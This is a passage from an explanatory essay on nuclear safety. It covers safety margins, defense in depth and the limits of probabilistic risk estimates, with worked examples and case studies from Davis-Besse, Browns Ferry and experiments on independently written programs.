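|---|---|---|
| Calculated peak | 1,600 °F | 1,950 °F |
| Less water than assumed | +200 °F | +200 °F |
| Error in the program | +150 °F | +150 °F |
| Actual peak | 1,950 °F | 2,300 °F |
| Weaker cladding fails at | 2,400 °F | 2,400 °F |
| Margin left | 450 °F | 100 °F |

In the worse accident, the fuel goes 100 °F over the limit and still survives. If the owner had used up the margin below the limit, raising the highest calculated peak to 2,200 °F, the same accident would have reached 2,550 °F and the cladding would have failed.

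Analysts could have included the first and last of these problems in a probability calculation by giving the pumps and the cladding wider ranges, but only if they had thought to do so. The margin covers an extra 350 °F whether it comes from the pumps, the program or something nobody has thought of, which is why it is useful against gaps in a risk model.

### Failures that no extra degrees prevent

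A margin helps only against problems that change the quantity engineers measured it in. If the emergency pumps at the hypothetical plant never start, the fuel passes 1,600, 2,200 and 2,600 °F in turn, and a few hundred degrees of margin only delay the damage. The remedy is another pump, which adds a layer of defense.

The temperature limit doesn't cover every way that fuel can fail. Pellets that have spent a long time in a reactor tend to crack into small pieces. If the cladding swells and bursts in an accident, the pieces can fall out into the core and block the flow of water, even if the cladding stays below 2,200 °F. This matters more now because US owners want to keep fuel in their reactors for longer.

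For this reason, Ralph O. Meyer petitioned the NRC in 2022 to replace the temperature and oxidation limits with a cap on the number of rods that burst, set at 1% of the core after a small pipe break and 10% after a large one. He said that German plants already had to meet this cap. The agency refused in *Licensing Safety Analysis for Loss-of-Coolant Accidents* (2025) because it was taking a risk-informed approach to emergency cooling, while his was deterministic. It also judged that, at the burnups it currently allows (burnup is the energy the fuel has already given off), too little fuel would escape to threaten cooling on a large scale. It agreed with him that its rule on more highly enriched fuel should deal with the problem.

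According to Armstrong, Pacheco Duarte and colleagues (2026), in *Review of ECCS Acceptance Criteria and Experimental Basis Evolution Toward Fuel Fragmentation*, the original regulation's limits on temperature and oxidation were stand-ins for the real aim, a core that water can still cool. The regulators wrote that aim into the regulation as well, partly to guard against kinds of failure they hadn't foreseen. The review also found that many tests on long-used fuel heated the samples at 5 °C per second, a rate that researchers had inherited from earlier work on brittleness and that doesn't represent a real accident. The evidence about fuel fragmentation may therefore not apply to every pipe break.

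Margins also give little help when the consequences jump just past the design level, which engineers call a cliff edge. Suppose the invented plant expects a flood of no more than 5 meters and has a 6-meter wall, with both diesel generators in the basement behind it. A flood of 5.9 meters does no damage, but one of 6.1 meters submerges both generators and perhaps the switches for everything else. The extra meter of wall makes the accident less likely but no less severe. Going slightly past the limit does less harm with cladding than with a flood wall, but cladding has a cliff edge too, because at some point its reaction with steam produces heat faster than the remaining coolant can remove it.

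Ferrante and colleagues warn against assuming that a component that meets its design requirements can never fail. They point out that protection weakens as an earthquake or a pipe break gets bigger, and that a large enough one can damage several barriers at once. An engineer who knows that the flood wall is 6 meters high still has to ask what a 6.1-meter flood would do, and move the generators upstairs if the damage would be severe enough.

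### Whether probabilities should replace safety factors

Engineers outside the nuclear industry have argued about margins in terms of safety factors. For generations, designers of bridges and buildings calculated the largest load a part would carry and made the part strong enough to carry a fixed multiple of that load, the safety factor. *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* (Doorn and Hansson, 2011) describes how probabilistic methods have increasingly replaced this practice.

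The case for replacing safety factors is that they don't reflect how much loads and strengths vary. A steel cable that carries 100 tons on average and breaks at 150 on average has a safety factor of 1.5. If the standard deviations are 10 tons for the load and 15 for the strength, the cable has about a 1 in 360 chance of breaking, assuming both follow a normal distribution. A second cable with the same averages, but standard deviations of 5 tons for both, has the same safety factor and a less than one in a trillion chance of breaking. A designer who relies on the safety factor may spend money on the second cable that should have gone to the first.

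Engineers also have trouble learning from experience whether a safety factor is the right size. *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* points out that engineers rarely know the actual stresses in a structure or monitor how far it bends, and that because most structures don't collapse, their reserve strength is generally unknown. A factor of 1.5 might be far too high for some uses, and a good safety record wouldn't show it.

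But the one-in-a-trillion figure isn't credible, because the calculation leaves out mistakes such as weak steel. Suppose the supplier ships steel of half the specified strength for one cable in 10,000. That cable breaks at 75 tons, so it will almost certainly fail under a load of 100. The real chance of failure is then about 1 in 10,000, a hundred million times the calculated figure, and almost all of it comes from the weak steel. With a safety factor of 2.5, the cable would be designed to break at 250 tons. One made of the weak steel would break at 125, so it would still hold the 100-ton load.

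Thorburn and MacArthur, two structural engineers, drew a different lesson from mistakes of this kind. They thought that too much attention to safety factors disguises the real risk, because the greatest danger to the public is a gross error in design or construction. The warning is fair, since no reasonable safety factor makes up for a missing bolt or a cable attached to the wrong beam. It applies equally to trusting a calculated probability, which also leaves out such errors. Mostly, it supports having somebody check the drawings and inspect the work.

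Vrouwenvelder, a specialist in the probabilistic method, writes in *Reliability based structural design* that the method should in principle be able to handle every uncertainty, but current practice still adds other safety concepts, such as designing structures to be robust.

Doorn and Hansson conclude that engineers need both probabilistic assessment and safety factors. They find probabilistic assessment particularly useful for setting priorities and judging the effects of safety measures, but in most applications it is too uncertain to give an objective probability of failure. They also find that safety factors remain indispensable against dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability.

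That seems right, but it doesn't tell a designer how large the factor should be. If designers can't assign a danger a meaningful probability, they have no obvious reason to prefer a factor of 2.5 to one of 1.5 or 4. Critics of defense in depth make the same complaint about the number of layers. Designers mostly choose the factor by experience and convention. The realistic calculation under 10 CFR 50.46 is a workable mixture of the two approaches. Analysts use probabilities to find out how close the fuel comes to the limit, but the limit stays at 2,200 °F however unlikely the accident is.

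### Davis-Besse

A part may have lost the generous margin its designers gave it. The best-known case is Davis-Besse, a reactor near Toledo, Ohio. The lid, or head, of its pressure vessel was a steel dome more than 6½ inches thick. It had a thin stainless steel lining on the inside, meant to resist corrosion, not to hold pressure. Metal tubes called nozzles pass through the head so that operators can move the control rods.

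In March 2002, a nozzle shifted while workers were repairing cracked nozzles, and beside it they found a hole in the head about 7 inches long and 4 to 5 inches wide. Corrosion had gone through all 6.6 inches of structural steel, leaving only the lining, which was about 0.3 inch thick, less than a twentieth of the original metal. The lining had bulged slightly but had held back water at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch.

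The cooling water in this type of reactor contains boric acid, which had leaked through a crack in the nozzle and eaten away the steel over several years. Engineers knew that boric acid corrodes this kind of steel, but many assumed that on such a hot surface the water would boil off and leave harmless dry crystals.

The corrosion left visible signs. Workers had seen rust-colored deposits on the head during earlier shutdowns and hadn't removed them all, so nobody could inspect the metal underneath. Air filters in the containment clogged with rust so often that staff had to change them every day or two. The leak was far below the one gallon per minute at which the license would have required action, so the leak limit did not protect the steel.

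The NRC nearly caught the problem in 2001. After other plants found cracked nozzles, the agency asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for its next refueling, and the agency's staff agreed to a shutdown in mid-February 2002. The staff estimated that the risk of waiting was small, but their estimate dealt with the chance that a cracked nozzle would break off and left out corrosion of the head. The NRC later calculated that the plant's defects, including the hole, had given it about a 6 in 1,000 chance of core damage over a year. That is about sixty times the 10⁻⁴ in the agency's guideline for total CDF.

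The margin worked in the sense that six and a half inches of steel took years to corrode, which gave the plant's operators more time to notice than a thinner head would have. But the extra thickness gave them only time, and that helped only if somebody looked at the metal. Every calculation that assumed a 6.6-inch head kept giving the same reassuring result while the steel corroded.

A margin therefore has to be monitored, both in the calculations and in the plant. For the calculations, the fuel regulation requires owners to tell the NRC at least once a year about any error or change that affects the calculated peak temperature, and within 30 days if the effect is more than 50 °F. Errors in opposite directions don't cancel out. If one correction raises the peak by 30 °F and another lowers it by 30 °F, the total counts as 60 °F and the owner has to report it within 30 days.

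The NRC's plans for large pipe breaks depend on inspections. The agency's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule proposed in July 2026, would let owners choose alternative requirements for breaks above a certain size, while breaks up to that size would stay under the existing requirements. The agency set the dividing line using a frequency of 10⁻⁵ per year, and the estimates behind it assume that owners will keep inspecting their pipes about as often as they have, for example once every ten years. Parts of the industry are using risk arguments to justify fewer inspections, and the NRC acknowledges that it doesn't know how longer gaps would affect the estimates. It would therefore require owners who choose the alternative requirements to inspect a sample of welds in their largest pipes, partly to find kinds of damage that nobody has predicted.

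## The argument for keeping layers and margins whatever the estimate says

Sooner or later, the owner of a reactor with a very low calculated risk will notice a layer or a margin that costs money and, according to the PRA, does almost nothing. The argument for keeping it anyway has five steps:

1. Every PRA omits some accident scenarios.
2. Analysts cannot work out from inside the PRA how much risk those scenarios carry.
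3. Layers and margins that engineers design without a particular cause in mind also protect against scenarios the PRA omits.
4. Owners can bear the cost of these layers and margins.
5. Owners should therefore keep them even where the PRA shows that they add little.

Few people dispute that PRAs omit scenarios. Scientists leave things out even when they understand the physics well and the stakes are high. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives the example of Castle Bravo, a 1954 nuclear test. Its designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but their model left out the effect of one ingredient, lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15. Its fallout irradiated a Japanese fishing boat, killing one fisherman.

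Analysts can't solve this by adding a chapter to the PRA on its omissions, because that chapter could have omissions too. Ord and colleagues make the same point about scientific arguments in general. Scientists can allow for a mistake in one part of an argument, for example by reaching the same result in two ways, but they need a further argument to allow for a mistake in the whole.

Layers and margins may also protect against scenarios nobody thought of, because many different causes lead to the same few dangers. Whatever goes wrong in a reactor core, the neighbors come to harm only if the fuel overheats and radioactivity gets out. A containment built to withstand a burst pipe will also hold back radioactivity from a core that melted for a reason nobody imagined, unless whatever melted the core also damaged the containment.

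*Uncertainty Quantification in Reactor Safety* (Wortman and Kee, 2022) describes a case in which a margin protected a reactor against an unknown problem. On December 18, 1995, an electrical fault shut down Unit 1 of the South Texas Project, and the control rods fell into the core to stop the chain reaction. Three of the 57 rods stopped less than three inches from the bottom, although the rods had passed their drop test after the last refueling. Engineers later found that radiation was making fuel assemblies prone to buckle, which nobody had known to be a problem in reactors of this type. The shortfall did no harm because the designers had given the rods more stopping power than the reactor needed, though they had not chosen that margin with buckling in mind. The shortfall was small, however, and the margin might not have covered rods that stuck halfway.

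The premise about cost is true of only some layers. An owner pays much less to maintain an existing containment than to build one.

### The NRC's reasons

In its 2018 guide for license changes, the NRC calls defense in depth an effective way to account for "unknown and unforeseen failure mechanisms or phenomena." The older style of analysis misses these too, so going back to it wouldn't help. An owner who wants to change a plant therefore has to show that a reasonable balance among the layers will remain, and may use PRA results as support but not as the only justification.

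Engineers seem to have had the same reason for defense in depth before they had PRAs. In a conference talk, *Tuesday Daily Plenary Session*, Apostolakis (2013) said that people in the 1960s and early 1970s knew how uncertain their ideas about accidents were but could not quantify the uncertainty. He called defense in depth their "very clever idea" for managing it.

The NRC also explains in the guide why it allows only small increases in risk, and only where enough defense in depth and margin remain. It must ensure "adequate protection" of the public whatever the cost. In theory, it writes, it could require only that and let owners drop any other measure that does little to reduce risk or costs more than it is worth. It rejected this looser policy because of uncertainty and because new safety problems keep emerging in the design, construction and operation of reactors, even though the industry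 is mature. The agency concludes that reactors should routinely run at "a prudent margin above adequate protection."

The idea of a safety margin also applies to a plant as a whole. If a plant only just provides adequate protection, the next problem discovered, such as the hole in the reactor's lid at Davis-Besse, will put it below that level. The NRC cites the numerical objectives it derives from its safety goals as an example of a prudent margin. The goals limit the added risk from a plant to 0.1% of the other risks the public faces.

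Neither passage contains an estimate of how large the unforeseen part of the risk might be. Ord and colleagues wrote about particle physics, but their method is a rough way to estimate it.

### The chance that the analysis is wrong

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues point out that this is the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound, and the argument might not be. Let C stand for the catastrophe, S for the argument being sound and F for its being flawed. Then

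P(C) = P(C | S) × P(S) + P(C | F) × P(F).

The report gives only P(C | S), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. The reader has to estimate P(F), the chance that the argument is flawed, and P(C | F), the chance of the catastrophe if it is. Ord and colleagues set both at one in a thousand as an illustration. Their product is one in a million, so if the report's figure is one in a billion, the reader's estimate should be about a thousand times as high.

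They base their guess that one argument in a thousand is flawed partly on retractions. Researchers who studied a large database of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 1 and 10 papers in every 1,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. A PRA isn't a biomedical paper, and many bad papers are never retracted, so this is only a rough guide.

A better example is the safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State. Physicists had calculated that the chance it would create a form of matter that consumed the Earth was below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, over a million times the estimated risk. The collider had already run for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick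 Bostrom found a flaw. The argument treated the survival of planets and stars as evidence of safety, but observers can exist only where their own planet has survived, so they would find it intact however dangerous the universe was.

Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the flaw and put the risk below 10⁻¹² per year, lower than before. The collider was safe even though the argument was wrong, which suggests that the chance of catastrophe given a flaw can be very small. Ord and colleagues find this chance the hardest number to estimate, and they admit that one in a thousand is only a supposition. The chance is probably much higher for reactors than for colliders, because everyone agrees that a reactor core can melt.

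Ord and colleagues argue that when a risk estimate is tiny, possible flaws in the analysis should raise it, even if the analysis is as likely to overstate the risk as to understate it. Analysts do build pessimistic assumptions into PRAs, which can make estimates too high. But if a calculated risk of one in a billion is too high, the true figure can be lower by at most one in a billion, while if it is too low, the true figure could be higher by far more than that. The effect is negligible for large risks, where a possible flaw might change 10% to 10.001%.

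According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the Earth with a black hole. No chain of human reasoning is anywhere near that reliable, so we can learn almost nothing from the figure about the total risk, except that the risk depends on whether the reasoning is sound.

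The formula also shows two ways to reduce the danger from a bad analysis. One way is to get an independent second analysis, which makes it less likely that everybody has missed the same flaw. Mangano and a colleague did something similar for the black holes, making three successive arguments, each meant to hold if the earlier ones failed. The other way is to add a layer or margin in the plant, which makes a catastrophe less likely if the analysis is flawed. Reactor owners can do both, but a second team of risk analysts tends to have the same training and methods as the first. A second analysis wouldn't have helped with smoke, because the standard fire models left it out.

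### An estimate of one in a million

Suppose that the PRA for an invented new reactor puts the frequency of large releases at 10⁻⁶ per year, one in a million. There is a 1% chance that the analysts have missed something serious, and if they have, the plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a large release each year. The formula gives

0.99 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per year.

That is eleven times the PRA's figure, and the possible omission accounts for more than 90% of it.

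One way to picture the 1% is to imagine a hundred reactors with equally careful analyses. Ninety-nine are as safe as their PRAs show, and one is a thousand times more dangerous. Nobody knows which one it is, so the best available figure for each reactor is the average risk across all hundred.

Suppose the owner is deciding whether to keep a layer that would stop 90% of the releases from scenarios the PRA omits. In the scenarios the PRA includes, the plant's other systems work so well that the layer stops only 10% of the releases.

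| Large releases per million years | Without the layer | With the layer | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRA's estimate | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Modeled scenarios, allowing for a 1% chance of an omission | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| Omitted scenarios | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Total of modeled and omitted | 11 | 1.9 | 9.1 |

According to the PRA, the layer prevents 0.1 releases per million years, about a ninetieth of what it really prevents. Even if it stopped every accident in the model, analysts could credit it with preventing no more than 1.0 per million years, because that is the entire estimated risk. At any plant with a very low risk estimate, each layer will therefore look nearly worthless, whether or not the estimate is right.

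The result depends heavily on the guesses. If the chance of a serious omission were 0.1% and the annual risk given such an omission were 1 in 10,000, omitted scenarios would add only 10⁻⁷ per year, a tenth of the PRA's figure, and the layer would hardly matter. The layer's assumed 90% effectiveness is also a guess, and a generous one if whatever the analysts missed could also disable the layer.

Davis-Besse suggests that the original guesses are plausible. It was one of about a hundred US reactors, and its defects gave it about a 6 in 1,000 chance of core damage over a year. Those defects included corrosion that the NRC's staff had left out of their estimate. But Davis-Besse is a single case, chosen because it went badly, and the containment might have held even if the core had melted.

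Ord and colleagues considered a reader who doubts their approach and thinks there is a 90% chance that taking estimates at face value is right. That reader should still raise the one-in-a-billion estimate about a hundredfold, to 10⁻⁷. By the same reasoning, the reader should double the new reactor's figure, from 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁶.

### Giving the unknown a probability

One objection is that this calculation undermines the argument it is meant to support. If analysts can use a formula to estimate the risk from what the PRA omits, they can add the result to the PRA's estimate and go back to deciding by a single number.

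Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, try to do roughly this using historical records. For the space shuttle, they began with a risk model built after both of its fatal accidents, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. Other researchers had applied that model to the shuttle as it was on its first flight and found about a 1 in 12 chance of losing the crew. One early analysis had put it between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. Benjamin and colleagues then removed what engineers had learned from the two accidents, to estimate what a detailed PRA would have found at the time. Just before Challenger's last launch, the shuttle's 25th, the real risk was about five times that estimate.

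They found different ratios for unmanned rockets. The real risk at the start was about ten times the known risk for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz family and three times for the American Atlas. For the American Delta the two were about equal, because its designers had replaced the parts that failed in its predecessor. The total risk typically fell by half over the first 40 or so flights, because engineers fixed each problem when it appeared. But when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam on the shuttle's fuel tank, debris struck the orbiter more often and the risk of losing the crew rose by about 80%.

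Benjamin and colleagues compared the Reactor Safety Study's estimate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years with the accident record. Three accidents worldwide (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) had involved core melting in about 15,000 reactor-years, or one in 5,000, which is four times the estimated rate. Over the first 4,000 reactor-years, the rate was ten times the estimate. If the study's figure had been right for every reactor, the chance of three or more such accidents would have been about 4%. But the study was about American reactors, and two of the three accidents happened outside the United States, one of them at a Soviet plant of a very different type.

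The comparison still gives a regulator a starting point. Multiplying the invented new reactor's 10⁻⁶ by ten gives 10⁻⁵, close to the figure from the formula. But the multiplier can mislead when the owner improves the plant. Suppose that another cooling pump cuts the modeled risk tenfold, to 10⁻⁷, and that whatever the analysts missed would disable this pump along with the others. Regulators who use the multiplier would conclude that the total risk had also fallen tenfold, to 10⁻⁶. By the formula, it has fallen only from 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.0 × 10⁻⁵. The multiplier shrinks the allowance for unknown risks whenever the known risks fall, even though the unknown risks may not have changed.

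Wortman and Kee reject numbers of this kind on principle, because any probability that engineers calculate rests on the information they have at the time. That information doesn't include undiscovered ways of failing, so the chance that one will defeat the plant's protections is undefined, not just hard to calculate. The calculation would be complete only if engineers knew that nothing remained to discover, which would require clairvoyance.

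Wortman and Kee are right that analysts can't calculate the number from the model itself, but Benjamin and colleagues got theirs by looking at how other estimates had turned out. Wortman and Kee's claim that quantitative risk analysis always produces optimistic results goes too far, because analysts sometimes make pessimistic assumptions to save effort or leave out equipment that would reduce the risk.

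Regulators can't avoid putting some value on the unknown risk. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay that compares AI risk with the warnings engineers gave before the Challenger launch, argues more generally that people who have to choose must work with rough and contested probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. A regulator who lets the owner remove the layer because the PRA shows little benefit is guessing that the omitted risk is close to zero, which is probably a worse guess than 10⁻⁵.

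The objection is partly right. A rough number for omissions is better than none, and if a layer did almost nothing under a fair estimate that included omissions, the argument would give no reason to keep it. The argument is against relying on the PRA's estimate alone. For the invented reactor, an analyst who included omissions would keep the layer, since it cuts the total from 11 releases per million years to 1.9.

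### Where the argument stops

Critics also complain that the argument would justify any amount of protection. However many layers a plant has, someone can imagine a scenario that gets through them all and ask for another. A related worry in debates about human extinction is called "Pascal's mugging." If tiny probabilities of enormous harm count, anyone who makes up a large enough harm can justify almost any demand.

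Ord and colleagues answer this with the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping it won't destroy the world, but nobody knows of a way that it could. Not dropping it seems just as likely to be disastrous, so the two possibilities cancel out. The possibilities don't cancel out when a reactor is missing a pump. The core contains enough radioactive material to do great harm and keeps producing heat after shutdown, so a missing pump is much more likely to cause an accident than to prevent one.

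The argument also gets weaker with each added layer. If each new layer stops 90% of the omitted scenarios that get past the others, the first prevents 9 releases per million years at the invented reactor, the second 0.9 and the third 0.09. These figures overstate the benefit of the later layers, because a scenario that defeats two layers may well defeat a third.

Still, regulators have often had no such figures and no rule for when to stop. In June 1997, the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards recommended a policy statement that would give "more guidance on the extent and nature of defense-in-depth" the Commission expected (NRC, 1998). Two years later, in its letter on the role of defense in depth, the committee complained of "arbitrary appeals to defense in depth" that had blocked or delayed changes supported by risk analysis.

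It gave four examples. NRC staff were reluctant to develop new limits on leaks from steam generator tubes, because the tubes are part of the barriers. The agency had held up criteria for revising its rule on changes that owners may make without permission. It had been too cautious about matching quality assurance to the importance of equipment, and slow to write requirements for software-based control systems.

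The software example seems the weakest. Redundant systems that run the same program can all fail at once for the same reason. Analysts find such failures hard to predict, so caution about software was not obviously arbitrary. The steam generator example is more convincing, if staff did refuse to reconsider a limit only because it concerned a barrier.

To remedy this, the committee proposed a limit on uncertainty, which it illustrated with a containment. In its example, regulators accept a CDF of 10⁻⁴, and a design just meets it. The containment would fail in about half of all core-damage accidents. A large NRC study of severe accidents had found that this is generally good enough to meet the goal for the neighbors' risk of dying soon after an accident. The design would therefore need nothing more if it were judged by the risk goals alone.

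Under the committee's proposal, the same containment could still be inadequate if the LERF estimate was too uncertain. An owner whose plant met all three limits (on CDF, LERF and the uncertainty in LERF) would have done enough.

This would make it much harder for regulators to ask for more protection without saying why. But it measures the wrong thing for the invented new reactor. The analysts might reasonably put its frequency of large releases between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 3 × 10⁻⁶, which is narrow enough to pass a fairly strict limit, and the 10⁻⁵ from possible omissions would still lie outside that range. The limit could even reward a worse analysis, because leaving a very uncertain scenario out of the PRA narrows the range. The committee's plan to prescribe protections for known gaps such as smoke would remove only part of the incentive to leave scenarios out.

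The NRC's commissioners had given a looser answer that March in *Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulation* (1999), the white paper that defined the agency's terms. They wrote that estimating what each layer contributes can help decide "how much defense makes regulatory sense," though the uncertainties might be substantial. This is good advice for layers that mainly stop accidents the PRA includes. For a layer that mainly guards against what the PRA omits, such an estimate needs a number like the 9 in the table, which has to come from outside the PRA.

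### What else the money could buy

The most practical objection is cost. An owner who spends $20 million on a layer against unknown accidents cannot spend that money on a known weakness that may be more dangerous.

Suppose a large release from the invented reactor would do $100 billion of damage and the plant will run for 40 years. On the PRA's figures, the layer is worth at most 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ × 40 × $100 billion, or $400,000. If the risks the PRA omits are included, the layer is worth about $36 million, so $20 million would be a reasonable price for it.

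Suppose the same $20 million could repair a known defect at another plant and remove a risk of 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ per year. By the same arithmetic, the repair is worth $100 million. If the company can afford only one, it should make the repair, and the objection is correct. But both are worth more than they cost, so the company should do both if it can.

An owner who asks permission to remove a layer usually hasn't promised to spend the savings on safety. The NRC's guide partly addresses this. The agency expects owners to use risk analysis to find where requirements should be stricter as well as where they could be looser. It also lets them combine several changes in one request, so that an improvement can offset an increase in risk. But they may not use an improvement that matters only in rare events, such as earthquakes, to offset an increase in risk from fairly common ones.

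Comparisons of this kind also tend to favor known risks. If analysts take all their figures from the PRA, they count the whole benefit of repairing the defect but only about a ninetieth of the benefit of the layer. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, a task force recommended that the NRC change its regulatory analysis guidelines to give defense in depth weight alongside the existing emphasis on "risk-based guidelines."

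The objection is most serious for expensive layers on new plants. If a containment costs so much that nobody builds the reactor, the electricity will come from another source, perhaps coal, which kills people through air pollution. On the figures above, the argument from omissions would justify spending $36 million on the layer, but not $500 million on a containment that did the same job. To justify the containment, someone would need evidence that omissions are more common or more dangerous than the example assumes, or a different reason, such as Kress's view that society values limiting the harm from accidents even when the odds are known.

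## When several layers fail from one cause

The case for keeping a layer that looks worthless in the PRA depends on the layer still working when something unforeseen goes wrong. The $36 million value of the layer at the invented new reactor rests on a guess that it would stop 90% of the accidents the PRA omits. If half of the unforeseen causes also disabled the layer, it would stop only 45% of those accidents and prevent 4.6 large releases per million years instead of 9.1. That would be worth about $18 million, less than the layer's price of $20 million.

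The case for layers therefore depends on how often one cause disables several of them. Engineers know a fair amount about this for pumps and generators but less for software. For whole plants, the evidence comes mostly from a few accidents.

### The beta factor

Engineers call each of a set of duplicate safety systems a train. If two trains each fail once in 100 demands and their failures are independent, they fail together once in 10,000 demands (0.01 × 0.01).

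The beta-factor method replaces that assumption with a slightly more realistic one. Karl Fleming, who later wrote with Silady, proposed it in the 1970s. Analysts divide each train's failures into those that affect it alone and those that disable both trains at once. The shared fraction is called beta. If beta is 5%, the two trains can fail together in two ways:

- A shared cause disables both: 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005.
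- Each fails for its own reasons: (0.95 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.00009.

The total is about 0.0006, six times the figure for independent trains. Shared causes account for 85% of it.

A third train hardly helps:

| Number of trains | Chance that all fail, per 10,000 demands, if independent | With 5% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 1 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 5.0 |

A third train would cut the risk by 99% if the trains were independent, but with shared failures it cuts the risk by about 15%. No number of further trains can bring the figure below 5, whereas keeping two trains and halving the fraction of failures that are shared would lower it to 3.5.

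An analyst who ignores shared causes will make the largest relative errors about the most reliable equipment. The invented plant's two diesel generators each fail one time in ten, so a 5% shared fraction raises the chance of losing both only from 1 in 100 to 1.4 in 100. For two trains that each fail once in 1,000 demands, the same fraction makes joint failure about 50 times as likely as it would be if they failed independently.

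Analysts estimate beta from records of past failures, and the NRC keeps a database of them, so a PRA can include common-cause failures. But these estimates cover only causes that have already occurred, and analysts normally apply them to similar trains doing the same job. They would have no reason to assign a beta to the invented plant's diesel generators and steam-driven pump, which have almost nothing in common except that smoke from one fire can ruin the controls of both.

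The simple method also assumes that a shared cause disables every train. Some causes would disable only two trains out of three, so a third train probably adds a little more protection than the table shows. More elaborate methods allow for this.

### Programs written separately

One possible remedy is to buy different equipment for each train. Researchers have tested a version of this idea on software, where identical copies share every programming error. In N-version programming, several teams write programs from one specification. The programs run side by side, and the system acts on the majority's answer. The method promised very high reliability on the assumption that programs written separately would fail independently.

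Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. In the experiment, 27 computer science students, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for part of a simple anti-missile system. They were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to read radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor by checking 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points would fit inside a circle of a given size.

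Each program first had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each program, since a common set might have eliminated mistakes that the programs shared. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the rest were right on more than 99% of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed together.

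Using programmers from two universities didn't prevent common faults. In a preliminary analysis, all of these faults involved programs from both. Four programmers had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but can when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one had forgotten that three points on a line can form an angle of either zero or 180 degrees, depending on their order. Some parts of the problem seem to have been difficult in a way that led people to the same mistakes.

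Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students blamed the result on a casual programming process and thought a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) that their programs had failed less often than the critics' programs, in the experiments for which the critics had published failure rates. They also found no evidence that the critics had tested whether their own programs failed independently. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics had run such a test on 20 programs from four universities and also rejected independence.

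Knight and Leveson studied only one small program, and they did not conclude that voting is useless. When three versions of the program voted, the majority failed on about 4 inputs in 100,000 on average, compared with 70 in 100,000 for a single version. That is a 17-fold improvement, but if the versions had failed independently, the majority would have failed on about 1 input in a million.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They used models from several companies and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the initial tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Letting three programs vote still cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387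 to 131. They regard this as strong evidence that the method is useful.

Much of that improvement is due to one bad program, which accounted for more than half of all the failures. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures each, so voting improved on them much less. Many of the faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a certain size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them. A group of three in which two programs made this mistake could fail on as many as 419 inputs, roughly as many as a single program with the mistake, because voting can't correct an error that the majority shares.

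Testing can't establish that the most critical programs fail independently. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability such software needs, and that the informal arguments for it are too weak for it to be taken as an axiom. For example, showing that two programs fail together less than once in a billion inputs would require running billions of inputs.

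### Browns Ferry, 1975

On March 22, 1975, workers at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama were checking for air leaks around cables that passed through a wall into the Unit 1 reactor building. One held a lit candle near the foam seal to see whether the flame moved. The foam caught fire, and the fire spread along the cables and burned for about seven hours. It damaged more than 1,600 cables, over 600 of which served safety systems.

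Unit 1 lost all its emergency core cooling systems because their cables ran close together, even though the systems had separate pumps and would have looked like several layers on an equipment list. The control rods had already shut the reactor down, and the operators kept the core covered by lowering the pressure and using the plant's ordinary pumps. The water level fell to about four feet above the fuel, but the core was undamaged, so the containment never had to hold a melting core.

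Analysts had not modeled the fire. The draft of the Reactor Safety Study, published the year before, contained no serious analysis of fires, and the final version that October added a rough estimate of the fire risk. The accident supports the argument about omissions, since a cause outside the model disabled several systems at once. It also shows that an analysis can omit things that help, because the plant survived on pumps nobody had counted as emergency equipment.

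### Three Mile Island, 1979

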